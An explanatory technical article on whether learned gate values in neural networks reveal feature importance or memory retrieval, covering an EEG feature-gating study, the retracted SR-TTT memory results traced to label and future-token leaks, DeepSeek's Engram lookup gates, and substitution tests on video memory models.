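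The gates sat between these features and the network that estimated the parameters. A small gate network took all seven features, averaged over the electrodes, and produced seven gate values for each simulated recording. The researchers standardised the features to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplied each feature at all five electrodes by its gate value. One version used independent sigmoid gates, and another used a softmax. The gates and the rest of the network were trained together on a single objective.

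As a reference, Deshmukh and colleagues removed one feature at a time, retrained the network from scratch and measured the loss in accuracy. They measured accuracy as R² between the true and estimated parameter values, averaged over the four parameters, where 1 means perfect recovery. They trained every version nine times, each time on a new set of 32,768 simulations, and tested it on 250 others. The gate score in the table is the gate value multiplied by the absolute value of the standardised feature, averaged over the test recordings.

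| Feature | Drop in R² after removal and retraining | Sigmoid gate score (rank) | Softmax gate score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 (7) | 0.094 (6) |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 (6) | 0.087 (7) |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 (4) | 0.123 (5) |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 (1) | 0.126 (2) |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 (2) | 0.132 (1) |
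| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 (5) | 0.124 (3) |

Removing total signal power did five times as much damage as removing any other feature, yet this feature had the lowest gate score with sigmoid gates and the second lowest with softmax gates. The retraining ranking had an average Spearman's rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones) of −0.607 with the sigmoid ranking and −0.556 with the softmax ranking. The correlation was negative in all nine runs. The sigmoid and softmax rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.643, so the gate scores were not just noise.

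The disagreement persisted without the total signal power feature, with a correlation of −0.410 for both kinds of gate. Without dominant frequency as well, the correlation was about −0.3. But part of the disagreement comes from how Deshmukh and colleagues calculated the score, because a standardised feature with a few extreme values has a smaller average absolute value than an evenly spread one, whatever its gate. When they used the gate values alone, the correlations weakened to −0.298 and −0.214.

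All nine runs also rank the same seven features. Two unrelated rankings of seven items have a correlation of at least 0.607 in absolute value about one time in six. The experiment therefore shows that these gates failed to reproduce the retraining ranking, but it is weak evidence that other gates would rank features in reverse.

Poor training does not explain the failure. Average R² was 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with sigmoid gates and 0.761 with the softmax. The uncertainty estimates were also sound, since the networks' 90% intervals contained the true value in 88 to 90% of cases. Deshmukh and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is fair for the sigmoid gates, but the softmax lowered R² by 0.03, about as much as removing Hjorth mobility did.

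### What retraining measures

Deshmukh and colleagues call retraining the gold standard and say that it measures a feature's causal contribution by construction. Retraining does measure the causal effect of withholding the feature from training. But the retrained network can learn to use the other features instead, so the result shows whether they can replace the missing feature, not how much the original network used it.

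*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a feature that trained models rely on can be replaced with little loss when the model is retrained. The outcome is X4 + X5 + X4 × X5 plus a little noise, and another feature, X3, is almost a copy of X4. The trained models relied mainly on X4 and X5, but removing each feature and retraining identified only X5 as important, because a new model can use X3 in place of X4. By the formula, losing X4 raises the error about a hundredth as much as losing X5. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) describes a case closer to the EEG result. When importance was measured by removing a feature and refitting, two correlated features with strong signals and large coefficients scored lower than a weaker feature that had no substitute.

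Researchers can find out what a trained model uses by shuffling one feature's values among the examples while leaving the model unchanged. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish what one fitted model uses from how much models of a given kind rely on a feature when trained on such data.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) explain in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling correlated features creates combinations that never occur, such as pregnant men, so the score depends on how the model behaves far from its training data. In their simulations, random forests and neural networks exaggerated the importance of correlated features, so they recommend alternatives such as retraining. Ewald and colleagues found a linear model that contained the term 0.36 × X1 − 0.36 × X2, where X2 was nearly a copy of X1. The two parts cancelled on real data, but shuffling either feature broke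 the cancellation and made both look important, although neither was related to the outcome. Drawing replacement values that fit the other features avoids impossible combinations, but a near-copy then hardly changes and scores close to zero, as it does with retraining.

In the EEG study, total signal power is the feature least likely to have a substitute, because the other six features, as usually defined, stay the same when a signal doubles in size. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both describe how fast the signal oscillates, so each might compensate for the loss of the other. The small drops after removing either one and retraining are therefore compatible with a network that used both heavily, as their large gate scores suggest. Frequency should also matter here because the synaptic time scale sets it. Removing both features together and retraining would test whether they compensate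 for each other. If they do, the drop should be much larger than 0.043, the sum of their separate drops.

The conclusion about total signal power still holds, because the gated networks must have used it despite its low gate score. They reached R² values of 0.792 and 0.761, while networks retrained without total signal power reached only about 0.55 to 0.58. A gated network that ignored it would have had the same information as the retrained networks and should have done about as badly.

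The next layer may have amplified total signal power after the gate reduced it, as in the rescaling argument. Or the information may have passed through the other gates, since the gate network uses total signal power as an input when it sets all seven values. To test these explanations separately, researchers could shuffle total signal power in a trained gated network, first only where the gate multiplies it and then only where it enters the gate network.

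Deshmukh and colleagues do not claim to know what the gates tracked. They recommend checking learned weights against a causal measure, such as retraining, before reporting them as importance. This was practical in their study, where all 90 training runs took about five hours on a laptop's graphics processor. Retraining is the right way to find out which measurements an analysis can do without, and these gates were a bad guide to that. The study also shows that the gates were wrong about the trained network's use of total signal power, but it does not establish whether they were wrong about its use of the other six features.

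## A memory gate that opened because of a data leak: SR-TTT

The EEG network learned its task properly, and only the interpretation of its gates was in doubt. In SR-TTT, the training itself was faulty, and a gate opened onto a memory that exposed answers the network should not have had. *SR-TTT* (Swamynathan, 2026) describes a small language model that compresses most of what it reads, keeps exact copies of a few surprising tokens, and uses a learned gate to mix those copies back in. Version 1 reported that this memory raised the recall of hidden strings by 20 and 23 percentage points, and interpreted the gate's opening as confirmation that the model was routing selectively. Swamynathan retracted the claims in version 2 after finding that the model could reach the right answers without remembering anything.

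### A compressed memory and an exact one

A standard transformer stores two vectors for every token it has read, a key for finding the token and a value that holds its content. It loses nothing this way, but the store grows with the text. Test-time training (TTT) replaces the store with a small model inside the network, whose weights change as the network reads. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, give the basic update as

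W(t) = W(t−1) − η ∇ℓ(W(t−1); x(t))

W(t) is the small model's weights after token t, and ℓ is a loss that measures how badly the small model reconstructs one view of the token from another. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that would raise this loss fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it, set by η, lowers the loss. The weights take up the same space after ten tokens or ten thousand. But later updates can overwrite earlier ones, so a code that appears once near the start of a long text may be lost by the end.

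SR-TTT adds a filter to catch such tokens. For each token the filter computes L(t) = ‖z(t) − v(t)‖², the squared distance between the small model's output z and the value v that it should have produced. Swamynathan calls this surprisal, but it is not the −log₂ p of the constructed example, and a likely word can still have a high score. A token goes to the exact cache if it meets two conditions:

L(t) > τ and (mean loss of the surrounding chunk) > 0.8 × τ

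The threshold τ is a running average of the 95th percentile of recent losses, so roughly one token in twenty can pass the first condition. The cache has a fixed size and drops low-priority entries when it is full. An attention step then searches the cache, and the gate α scales the result:

output = TTT(x) + α × CacheAttention(x)

### What version 1 read into the gate

Swamynathan tested a four-layer model with 15.8 million parameters on simple children's stories, each with a random string of eight letters and digits hidden in it. The model had to reproduce the string at the end. When the string was halfway through the text, plain TTT got all eight characters right in 10% of cases and SR-TTT in 33%. At three quarters of the way through, the figures were 17% and 37%. The gate had opened to about 0.1 in three of the four layers, and version 1 presented this as validation of "the selective routing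 hypothesis".

The gate could not have shown that even with sound training. Its formula is α = clamp(θ, 0, α_max), where θ is a set of learned numbers and the clamp keeps them between 0 and α_max. The formula does not depend on the current token, so a trained α is the same for a hidden code as for "the", and any selection has to come from the filter or the attention step.

The training schedule also pushed the gate open. When Swamynathan trained all the parts together from the start, the gates closed to 0 and the model ignored its cache. Version 1 plausibly attributes this to noise from a TTT model that had not yet learned anything useful. Swamynathan then trained for 7,000 steps without the cache, froze the TTT part, and trained with the cache for another 3,000, so that only changes to the new components could lower the loss. Under that schedule, one would expect the gate to open with any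 cache that helped at all.

To have "helped at all", the cache's output only has to point, on average, in a direction that lowers the training loss. Let c(t) be the cache's contribution for token t, and g(t) the gradient of the loss with respect to the output at that token. The slope of the loss with respect to α is the sum of g(t) · c(t) over all tokens, and training raises α as long as this sum is negative. A correctly retrieved string would make it negative, as would a constant correction that makes every prediction slightly better or a leaked copy of the answer.

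Version 1 had other warning signs. The caption of its main figure gives the text length as 2,048 tokens, but the chart of exact matches is titled "All Lengths". A heatmap of SR-TTT's advantage in the same figure includes losses of 7.0 and 7.7 points.

### How the answer reached the model

One fault was an off-by-one error in the labels. A language model should receive the tokens up to position t and predict the token at t+1. If the labels are shifted by one place, the "correct" prediction at position t is the token at t, which the model has just read. For example, if the hidden string begins K7Q, the model should have to produce Q from memory after reading K and 7, but the shifted label is 7. The model can learn to produce 7 by copying its input, without any memory of the earlier text.

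The other fault was that the cache could hold tokens from later in the text than the one being processed. During training and in many tests, a model processes a whole text at once, including the answer at the end. If nothing hides the later entries, the model can look up what comes next while processing a token near the start. The filter is built to send tokens that are hard to reconstruct to the cache, and these include the tokens of a random string. Opening the gate then helps the model predict the next token, but this benefit disappears when the model writes its own text, because the next token does not exist yet.

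Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Mask Is Not the Model* that leaks of this kind are hard to notice because they lower training loss and perplexity, which researchers use to choose models. They encountered three such faults while building their own model, and none produced obvious anomalies during training. In one, a doubled shift, two individually correct alignment steps together exposed one future token.

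Routers can leak in the same way. In a mixture-of-experts model with "expert choice" routing, each expert picks its highest-scoring tokens from a chunk of text, so its choice of a given token depends partly on later tokens. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) calculates that with nine such layers the routing could carry more than 50 bits per token, while identifying one token among 100,000 takes only about 17. In a model with two billion parameters, picking from chunks of 512 tokens made the loss drop abnormally compared with larger chunks, and the drop disappeared when the tokens were shuffled out of their original context. From the loss alone, the router would have seemed to work better with small chunks.

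### An impossible task and a changed ending

Swamynathan exposed the faults with two tests. In the first, the data made retrieval impossible, so a model that relied on memory could only guess. Guessing among 26 letters and ten digits gets about 3% of characters right, but the model scored 100%.

A model should fail this control unless it reads the answer from somewhere else instead of retrieving the string. The impossible data serve as a null model for retrieval. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) applies the same logic to programming, with tasks that a language model can pass only by cheating.

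The second test changed only the last eight tokens of a text and compared the model's outputs before and after. The output at position 0 changed, even though it should depend only on the first token, which was the same in both versions. Information from the end of the text had therefore reached its beginning.

The two tests catch different faults. Misaligned labels are outside the network, so a network trained on shifted labels, with no other fault, would pass the second test while learning only to copy. The impossible task detects both faults, but a perfect score on it shows only that the answer is getting in, not which fault is responsible.

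Kim and colleagues developed the second test into a general audit. They run a model on two texts that differ only in the last token and compare the vectors at every earlier position in every layer. The differences should all be exactly zero, so the first layer with a nonzero difference is where the leak begins. They planted 192 faults in eight public models, and the audit traced every one to the right layer. Inspecting the attention masks, which is how engineers usually check for leaks, found none of the faults because the information leaked through paths that the masks do not control. Comparing only the final outputs, as in the SR-TTT test, detected every planted fault they tried it on but could not locate them.

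A test that finds no leak still needs to be checked. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) runs the unchanged text twice to measure how much the outputs vary for numerical reasons, and confirms that the changed ending alters the outputs after the cut. Kim and colleagues add that the test text must be longer than the blocks in which a model processes its input. They found that two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, leak future information, but only across the boundaries between blocks of 256 and 128 tokens. Their usual 48-token test text would have missed both leaks.

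A perturbation test can't detect a leak in a gated memory while the gate is closed, because when α is 0 the cache contributes nothing to the output. A test of SR-TTT at the end of its first training stage would therefore have found no leak. The test has to be run with the gate open, if necessary by setting α to 1 by hand.

### What was left after the correction

With the faults repaired, the reported gains of 20 and 23 points disappeared, and exact match was 0% in 2,250 paired trials (750 for each of three comparisons). If the trials are independent, the true success rate of the tested models is below about 0.13%, with 95% confidence.

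Exact match is a strict measure, though. A model that got each character right 30% of the time, ten times better than guessing, would produce all eight only once in about 15,000 attempts if the characters are independent. When every model scores zero, the comparison can't show whether the cache helped a little. Finding where the process failed is more informative, and version 2 divides the failure into storage, addressing and readout.

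Storage fails if the string is not in the cache when the model has to recall it, and the filter's second condition makes this quite possible. In an invented example, a 64-token chunk contains a hidden string of eight tokens with a loss of 2 each, the other tokens each have a loss of 0.5, and the threshold is 1. Each token of the string is far above the threshold, but the chunk's mean loss is 0.69, below the required 0.8, so the filter rejects the whole string. The condition is presumably meant to keep out isolated noise, but a short code in a predictable passage has a similar loss pattern.

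Addressing fails if the string is in the cache but the attention step does not single it out. Cui (2026), in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, found this problem in HOLA, a related design that also adds an exact cache to a compressed memory. The compressed memory requires vectors scaled to length 1, which made the attention scores so close together that a perfect match among 64 entries received only about 3.5% of the weight, compared with 1.6% under an even split. The cache then returns an average of all its entries. Rescaling the vectors for the cache alone raised the possible score for a perfect match from 0.83 to about 11, which is enough to give it nearly all the weight if the other entries don't match. In a small HOLA model with 46 million parameters, this lowered perplexity from 70.1 to 59.5, whereas changing which tokens were kept had shifted it by less than 1.5.

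Readout fails when the memory returns the right entry but the rest of the network does not turn it into the right characters. The gate is part of this last stage, so its value gives no information about the other two. Even for readout, a small α is ambiguous because later weights can compensate for it, as with the EEG gates.

### Why surprise favours the beginning of a text

Repairing the leaks does not remove another weakness of the filter. The small model inside a TTT layer starts each text without having been trained on any of it, so at first it reconstructs almost everything badly. Sun and colleagues plotted the reconstruction loss along sequences of 2,048 tokens in a model with 125 million parameters, and the loss after each update fell further as the layer processed more tokens. A high loss near the start therefore reflects how little text the layer has processed as much as it reflects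 the token itself.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the loss of an ordinary word falls from 1.0 at the start of a text to 0.4 by the middle, and that a rare string adds 0.4 wherever it appears. A rare string in the middle then has a loss of 0.8, less than an ordinary word at the start. A cache that ranks tokens by their loss will fill up with the opening words and keep them. The threshold in SR-TTT is a running average of recent losses, which corrects for this only in part, because the average lags behind falling losses and stays too high for the tokens that come next.

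The opening of a text may be inherently harder to predict, or more important, than the rest. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) describes data that separate inherent difficulty from the effect of context. Each sequence is rotated by a random amount, so that with equal context the tokens at every position are equally hard to predict on average. If loss still falls with position, the extra context must be responsible. For a filter like SR-TTT's, the obvious correction is to compare each token's loss with the typical loss at the same position.

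HOLA's results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Cui hid a number a tenth of the way into a text of about 4,000 tokens and tried several rules for choosing which tokens to keep in a cache. Accuracy was 0.55 with no cache, and fell to 0.22 when the cache kept the most surprising tokens, those with the largest reconstruction error. Multiplying the error by the model's write gate, which sets how strongly each token changes the compressed memory, raised accuracy to 0.67. Cui's explanation is that error alone doesn't account for how strongly the model writes a token to memory. Position bias could add to the problem, because a number at that depth competes for 64 places in the cache with some 400 earlier tokens whose errors may be inflated.

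Surprise also has a more general flaw as a guide to what to store. *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) argues that it measures how difficult a token is, and a token can be difficult either because it depends on something far back in the text or because it is random. A model that stores random tokens fills its memory with noise. In a hidden-string test, however, the random token is the one the model has to recall. Simple stories with a hidden code are therefore about the most favourable setting for a surprise filter, yet the corrected SR-TTT still scored zero.

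### How far the retraction reaches

The corrected experiment covers one model size (15.8 million parameters), one random seed and one format of hidden string. It removes the evidence for version 1's gains and for its interpretation of the gate, and it shows that this design, trained this way at this scale, did not recall the strings. A larger model might fail at a different stage or not at all. The result also doesn't settle whether an exact cache can work when its contents are chosen by how surprising they are, and two related designs suggest that it can.

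*LoLA* (McDermott, Heath and Parhi, 2025) uses almost the same signal as SR-TTT, the distance between a stored value and what the compressed memory returns for its key. But it first computes this score when a token leaves a window of recent text, then recomputes it at every update while the token stays in the cache. An early token with an inflated score can therefore be removed once the compressed memory has improved. LoLA adds the cache to an already trained model with eight billion parameters, with no gate and no further training, so the model could not have learned to exploit a leaky cache. On texts of about 4,000 tokens, recall of a hidden number rose from 0.6% to 97.4%. Part of that gain could come from the larger memory, but the original model reached only 8.8% when given a recent-text window as large as both of LoLA's stores combined.

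The evidence for HOLA is more mixed. At 340 million parameters and 32,000 tokens, it found the hidden item in 58% of cases, compared with 14% without a cache. At 2,000 tokens, on a task with several questions about the text, it did slightly worse than the model without a cache (0.18 against 0.24). The main results come from a single seed. HOLA lowered perplexity by 16% with only 12,480 additional parameters. A leak can also lower perplexity sharply, so a perturbation test would be worth running and would take only two forward passes, although Cui's cache is designed to admit only tokens the model has already read.

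Cui also ran a comparison that version 1 of SR-TTT lacked. Version 1 compared a model with a surprise-filtered cache to a model with no cache, so even a real gain might have come from having any exact memory rather than from the surprise filter. Cui kept the cache but filled it with the most recent tokens instead of the most surprising ones. Recall at 32,000 tokens dropped from 58% to 24%, so most of the recall gain depended on which tokens the cache kept. For perplexity, the cache of recent tokens achieved about half the improvement.

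## Whether an open memory gate means that content was retrieved: Engram and video memory

The gate in SR-TTT had the same value for every token, so it could not select anything. Engram, a memory module from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has a gate that changes with each token and depends on how well the retrieved memory fits the preceding text. An open gate in Engram is therefore more plausible evidence that the network found a stored phrase and used it. But the gate may open at names and set phrases even when the memory returns the wrong entry, and an open memory may help the network regardless of what the memory contains.

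### How Engram looks up a phrase

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* that much of language consists of fixed local patterns. A standard transformer needs several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. Their method, Engram, replaces some of this work with a lookup in large tables of learned vectors.

For each token, Engram looks up the phrase formed by the last two tokens and the one formed by the last three. It first maps variants such as "Apple" and "apple" to the same number. A hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles its input, then turns each phrase into a row number in a table. The tables have far fewer rows than there are possible phrases, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row (a collision). To reduce the effect of collisions, Engram uses eight hash functions for each phrase length, each with its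 own table, and joins all the retrieved rows into one vector e. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the same phrase retrieves the same rows in every text.

The gate brings in the context. Learned weights turn e into a key k and a value v, and the network compares the key with h, the token's current vector in the residual stream:

α = σ(RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(k) / √d)

RMSNorm rescales a vector so that the root mean square of its entries is 1, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. The number of entries is d. The network then adds α × v to the residual stream. Cheng and colleagues explain that α should approach zero when the memory contradicts the context, which would suppress errors from collisions and phrases with several meanings.

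Apart from any learned scaling inside RMSNorm, the expression in brackets equals √d times the cosine of the angle between h and k. In the main model d is 2,560, so √d is about 50.6. Unrelated vectors have a cosine near 0, which puts the gate near its neutral value of 0.5, while cosines of 0.05 and −0.05 give 0.93 and 0.07. A slight alignment is therefore enough to open the gate. The formula doesn't require the key to represent what the phrase means, and training can produce that alignment in any way that lowers the loss.

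A low gate value does not fully keep the memory out of the output either. The original Engram also applies RMSNorm to the gated vectors, passes them through a small convolution that mixes each token's vector with those of a few earlier tokens, and adds the result to the output. If RMSNorm works on each token separately, as it usually does, it cancels the multiplication by the gate value α, and the memory enters the convolution at full strength unless the gate is almost exactly zero. This path seems to matter little, since removing the convolution raised the loss only marginally.

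### The heatmaps

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in Engram's tables, and plotted its gate values over sample sentences. The gates are more open at the ends of names such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", and of set phrases such as "By the way". In Chinese, they are more open on the name of the physician Zhang Zhongjing and on the expression for the Four Great Inventions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that Engram identifies such patterns, so the rest of the network does not have to memorise them.

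The model has Engram modules at layers 2 and 15, and its residual stream has four parallel branches, each with its own gate, so every token has eight gate values. Cheng and colleagues report in a footnote that not every branch had an interpretable pattern, and that the heatmaps show the values "most strongly correlated with semantic pattern matching".

Picking the best of eight gates produces some correlation by chance. If eight independent gates had nothing to do with names, the correlation between each gate and the presence of a name over a 20-token text would average zero, but the highest of the eight would average about 0.33. The pattern recurs across several sentences and two languages, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The heatmaps are reasonable evidence that at least one gate tends to open at the end of familiar phrases. They don't show what the other gates do with the same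 phrases, and, like lists of top-activating examples, they cover only a few chosen sentences. The end of a name also differs from other tokens in rarity and predictability, and a gate could respond to either.

Cheng and colleagues also switched off Engram's output in a trained model. The model's scores on tests of factual knowledge fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while its reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93%. They conclude that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge. That is plausible for this trained model, although they note that switching off Engram can itself cause damage.

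A model that never had Engram learns nearly as many facts and stores them elsewhere. The model used for this comparison has the same total size and uses the freed parameters for more experts. It scored 48.8% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and the Engram model scored 50.7%. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and works, the scores were 19.2% and 19.4%. The gain was much larger on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 50.9% to 55.9%. The switch-off test shows where the Engram model's facts depend on the memory, but it removes everything the module provides at once, so it can't separate the effect of the right row from the effect of having some row.

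### Higher gate values where the loss was higher

In *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, Lin (2026) tested whether collisions limit Engram's performance. Lin gave each of the 100,000 most frequent two-token phrases and the 100,000 most frequent three-token phrases its own row, left rarer phrases in the shared tables, and kept the total number of parameters the same. The models were small, with 185 million parameters outside the memory, and trained on about 82 million tokens. The separate rows made no measurable difference to the loss, which was 4.480 with them and 4.481 without them, while repeated runs varied by about 0.01.

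Lin then compared tokens that complete a frequent phrase with tokens that complete a rare one. Early in training, the frequent group had lower loss, by as much as 0.15 to 0.25 depending on the model. Later, the rare group had lower loss, by as much as 0.09 to 0.18. The average gate value stayed higher for frequent phrases throughout. Lin calls this a gating mismatch and suggests that the network came to rely on frequent phrases early, while their loss was low, and that the gate's weights did not adjust later.

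An open gate can be correct even when the loss is high, because the loss depends on how hard the token is as well as on what the memory adds. In an invented example, opening the gate lowers the loss from 5.6 to 5.1 on a frequent phrase and from 4.0 to 3.9 on a rare one. The frequent phrase has the higher loss either way, but it gains five times as much from the memory, so its gate should be more open.

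Frequent phrases may well be harder to continue than rare ones. Almost any noun can follow "of the", but "Alexander the" is usually followed by "Great". A model learns the common contexts first because it sees them most often, so for a while their loss is lower. Once it has learned the rare contexts too, the common ones have higher loss because their next word is inherently less certain. This reversal happens even if the gate and the memory work perfectly.

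Lin's other results fit this account. When Lin restricted the frequent group to the top 20,000 phrases of each length, the later advantage of rare phrases reached 0.18, compared with 0.13 for the top 50,000 and 0.10 for the top 100,000. Phrases like "of the" make up more of a smaller group. Lin instead argues that frequent phrases with separate rows overfit, and that collisions delay this. But the models trained on 82 million tokens from a set of 95 million, so most of the text appeared in training at most once. That leaves little room for overfitting, especially on the phrases with the most examples.

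Lin also sorted tokens by gate value, using a model with ordinary hashing.

| Gate value | Average loss | Share of frequent phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 3.94 | 27.3% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 3.90 | 34.1% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 3.94 | 47.7% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4.63 | 67.2% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 5.28 | 76.2% |

Lin takes these figures as confirmation of the mismatch between frequent and rare phrases, but the difference between the two groups seems to explain little of the increase in loss. In this model, their losses differed by only 0.07 at the end of training. The share of frequent phrases rises by 49 percentage points from the bottom of the table to the top, which would raise the average loss by 0.49 × 0.07, or about 0.03. The actual increase is 1.34. Nearly all of it must come from differences within the groups, where gates are more open on harder tokens. That could be a fault, or it could mean that the memory contributes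 most where the rest of the network is least certain.

To decide, a researcher would have to change the gate on the same token in the same context and measure the loss again. For example, they could take the trained model, lower the gate slightly at every frequent phrase, and raise it slightly at every rare one. If the average loss falls, the gate values were wrong in the way Lin proposes. If it rises, the higher gate values for frequent phrases were helping despite the higher loss. Small changes would avoid most of the disruption that closing the gate could cause.

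Further training might also have removed the difference, since Lin reports that the gap between the two average gate values was still shrinking when training stopped. The gap also varied by layer, and at the deepest of the three Engram layers, the models with separate rows had slightly lower gate values for frequent phrases than for rare ones.

### Constant gates, swapped lookups and a table of noise

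One common type of image generator encodes an image as a grid of tokens and predicts them one by one, much as a language model predicts text. In *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) added Engram to such a model, which used a 16-by-16 grid. They reasoned that a memory for recurring patterns should be especially useful there, because local patterns such as sky, fur and brick recur across hundreds of kinds of image.

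Engram did not improve the images. Wang and colleagues measured quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. The model without Engram scored 2.02. Every Engram model of the same total size did worse, and the one they studied in detail scored 2.43.

They then fixed that model's gate at a constant value for every token. They calculated the following scores from 10,000 images instead of 50,000, which makes them higher than the scores above, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

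| Gate | FID |
|---|---|
| 0 | 115.09 |
| 0.10 | 4.49 |
| 0.25 | 4.52 |
| As learned | 4.89 |
| 0.50 | 4.92 |
| 0.75 | 6.30 |
| 1.00 | 6.53 |

Constant gates of 0.10 and 0.25 did at least as well as the learned one, so the token-to-token variation that a gate heatmap displays had no measurable benefit for image quality in this model. The test covers only one trained model, so the small advantage of the constant gates may be noise.

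The collapse to a score of 115 with the gate closed reflects how much this network had come to depend on Engram, as did the language model's factual scores with the module switched off. It doesn't show that the memory is essential, because a model that never had Engram scored better than any model that did.

For the next test, Wang and colleagues kept the image the same and changed only the tokens that determine which rows Engram retrieves. They took these tokens from another image of the same class (a goldfish for a goldfish), an image of a different class, or a random image. In two other conditions, they made every lookup return the same row or filled the table with random numbers. In each case, they compared the model's predictions with its original ones.

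| Change to the lookup | Average rank of the original first choice | Overlap with the original top five |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the same class | 4.46 | 63% |
| Tokens from a different class | 4.62 | 63% |
| Random tokens | 6.07 | 61% |
| Same row every time | 292.94 | 19% |
| Table of random numbers | 1,313.50 | 1% |

They conclude that the model does not use the lookup to select content, because it made almost no difference whether the substitute came from the same class. But class is the wrong thing to match, because Engram's lookup uses only two or three neighbouring tokens, and two images of goldfish need not have the same tokens at the same position. With its own tokens, the model's first choice has rank 1 and the top-five overlap is 100% by definition. Any substitute moved that choice down to between fourth and sixth place on average and replaced more than a third of the top five.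 The rows for the actual local pattern therefore did affect the predictions, though far less than having a varied, trained table did.

In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a new model with fixed random numbers in its table and let everything else learn as usual. Its FID was worse than with the learned table (2.53 against 2.43), but its Inception Score, which rewards images that a classifier recognises confidently, was better (285 against 259). They interpret Engram in image generation as a "gated architectural side-pathway", whose contribution comes mostly from the extra route through the network and only slightly from what the table holds.

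This is good evidence that the table did not need to learn anything. It is weaker evidence against lookup, because a random table still gives each local pattern its own fixed vector, apart from collisions, and the trainable weights after the table can learn how to respond to each vector. A stricter null model would draw a new random vector at every lookup, so that the vector carried no information about the tokens.

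The claim about the extra route also lacks a control. The Engram models had a narrower main network than the model that scored 2.02, to keep the total size constant (the one studied had 640 entries per token vector instead of 768). The missing control is this narrower network trained without any Engram module. If it scored about 2.5, neither the route nor the table contributed much. If it scored far worse, the route helped even when the table contained noise.

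### Video models with the wrong memory

Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, separate two questions that ordinary ablations combine: how much a memory helps, and how much of that help depends on retrieving the right thing. Their method is a form of activation patching. At the moment when the model reads its memory, they replace the retrieved vector and leave everything else unchanged. They then calculate how much of the benefit survives:

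recovery = (S(substitute) − S(none)) / (S(correct) − S(none))

S is the model's performance with each kind of memory. Recovery is 1 if the substitute works as well as the correct memory and 0 if it works no better than no memory.

Their main tests used a model that predicts how a scene will look from a camera's movements. They kept this model fixed and trained only a small memory with a gate. When the camera returned to a place, the memory supplied stored views of it. On Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of people doing skilled activities, the correct memory lowered the prediction error on these returns from 0.851 to 0.456. A memory from a different scene gave 93% of this reduction, and an average over the memories in the training data gave all of it.

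In a separate run on 100 returns, they also recorded the gate.

| Memory supplied | Recovery | Gate value |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 1.000 |
| From the wrong scene | 99% | 1.000 |
| Average of training memories | 103% | 1.000 |
| One fixed vector, trained for the purpose | 36% | 1.000 |
| Random vector | 0% | 0.586 |
| Zeros | 0% | 0.499 |

The gate was fully open for the wrong scene and for an average that contained nothing about the video. It was just as open for the fixed vector, which recovered only about a third of the benefit, so its value did not track whether the memory helped. When Tiwari and colleagues gradually moved the average memory away from anything seen in training, recovery fell from 102% to 32% before the gate began to close. The gate did respond to some differences, with lower values for random vectors and zeros, but a value of 1.000 did not show whether the model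 had retrieved the right view.

Tiwari and colleagues propose that an average memory helps by repairing the model's internal representation, moving it back towards the kind of vector the rest of the network handles well. Two further tests support this. Recovery fell steadily as the substitute moved further from real training memories. When they changed only the direction of the added signal and kept its strength constant, recovery dropped from 101% to 29% and then to almost nothing, so the benefit doesn't come from adding just any strong signal.

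The same method gave very different results in other systems. SAM 2, which follows an object through a video, scored 0.926 with its correct memory and 0.182 with the memory of another object. When an object came back into view after disappearing, the substitution lowered the score from 0.459 to zero. WorldMem, which generates scenes from the video game Minecraft, was intermediate. A memory of the wrong place on the same journey recovered 94% of the benefit, and one from a different journey through a different landscape recovered 44%. These differences make it unlikely that the substitution method fails to detect content.

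The first model's result also varies more than the Ego-Exo4D figures suggest. On 7-Scenes, a collection of indoor recordings, the average memory again recovered the whole benefit. On another indoor collection it recovered about 70% (interval 59% to 94%), but that test used only two recordings.

### What carries over to text

SAM 2 needs the stored content because it often can't tell from the current frame which object it should follow. The scene predictor has other information about what a plausible view looks like, so a generic correction may be enough to lower its error. A language model that has to say who wrote an obscure novel is like SAM 2, because grammar and context don't determine the name. A generic contribution could help much more when the model is predicting the next word of an ordinary sentence. The image and video results therefore show that an open gate doesn't always mean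 that content was retrieved, but they don't show how often that inference fails in text.

*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a study of how to compress the memory tables of two released language models. Both models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, use an Engram-style gate. Setting every row of these tables to zero lowered DeepSeek's score on PopQA from 52.4% to 15.6% and Qwen's from 39.6% to 26.7%. The answers remained well formed but named the wrong people and works.

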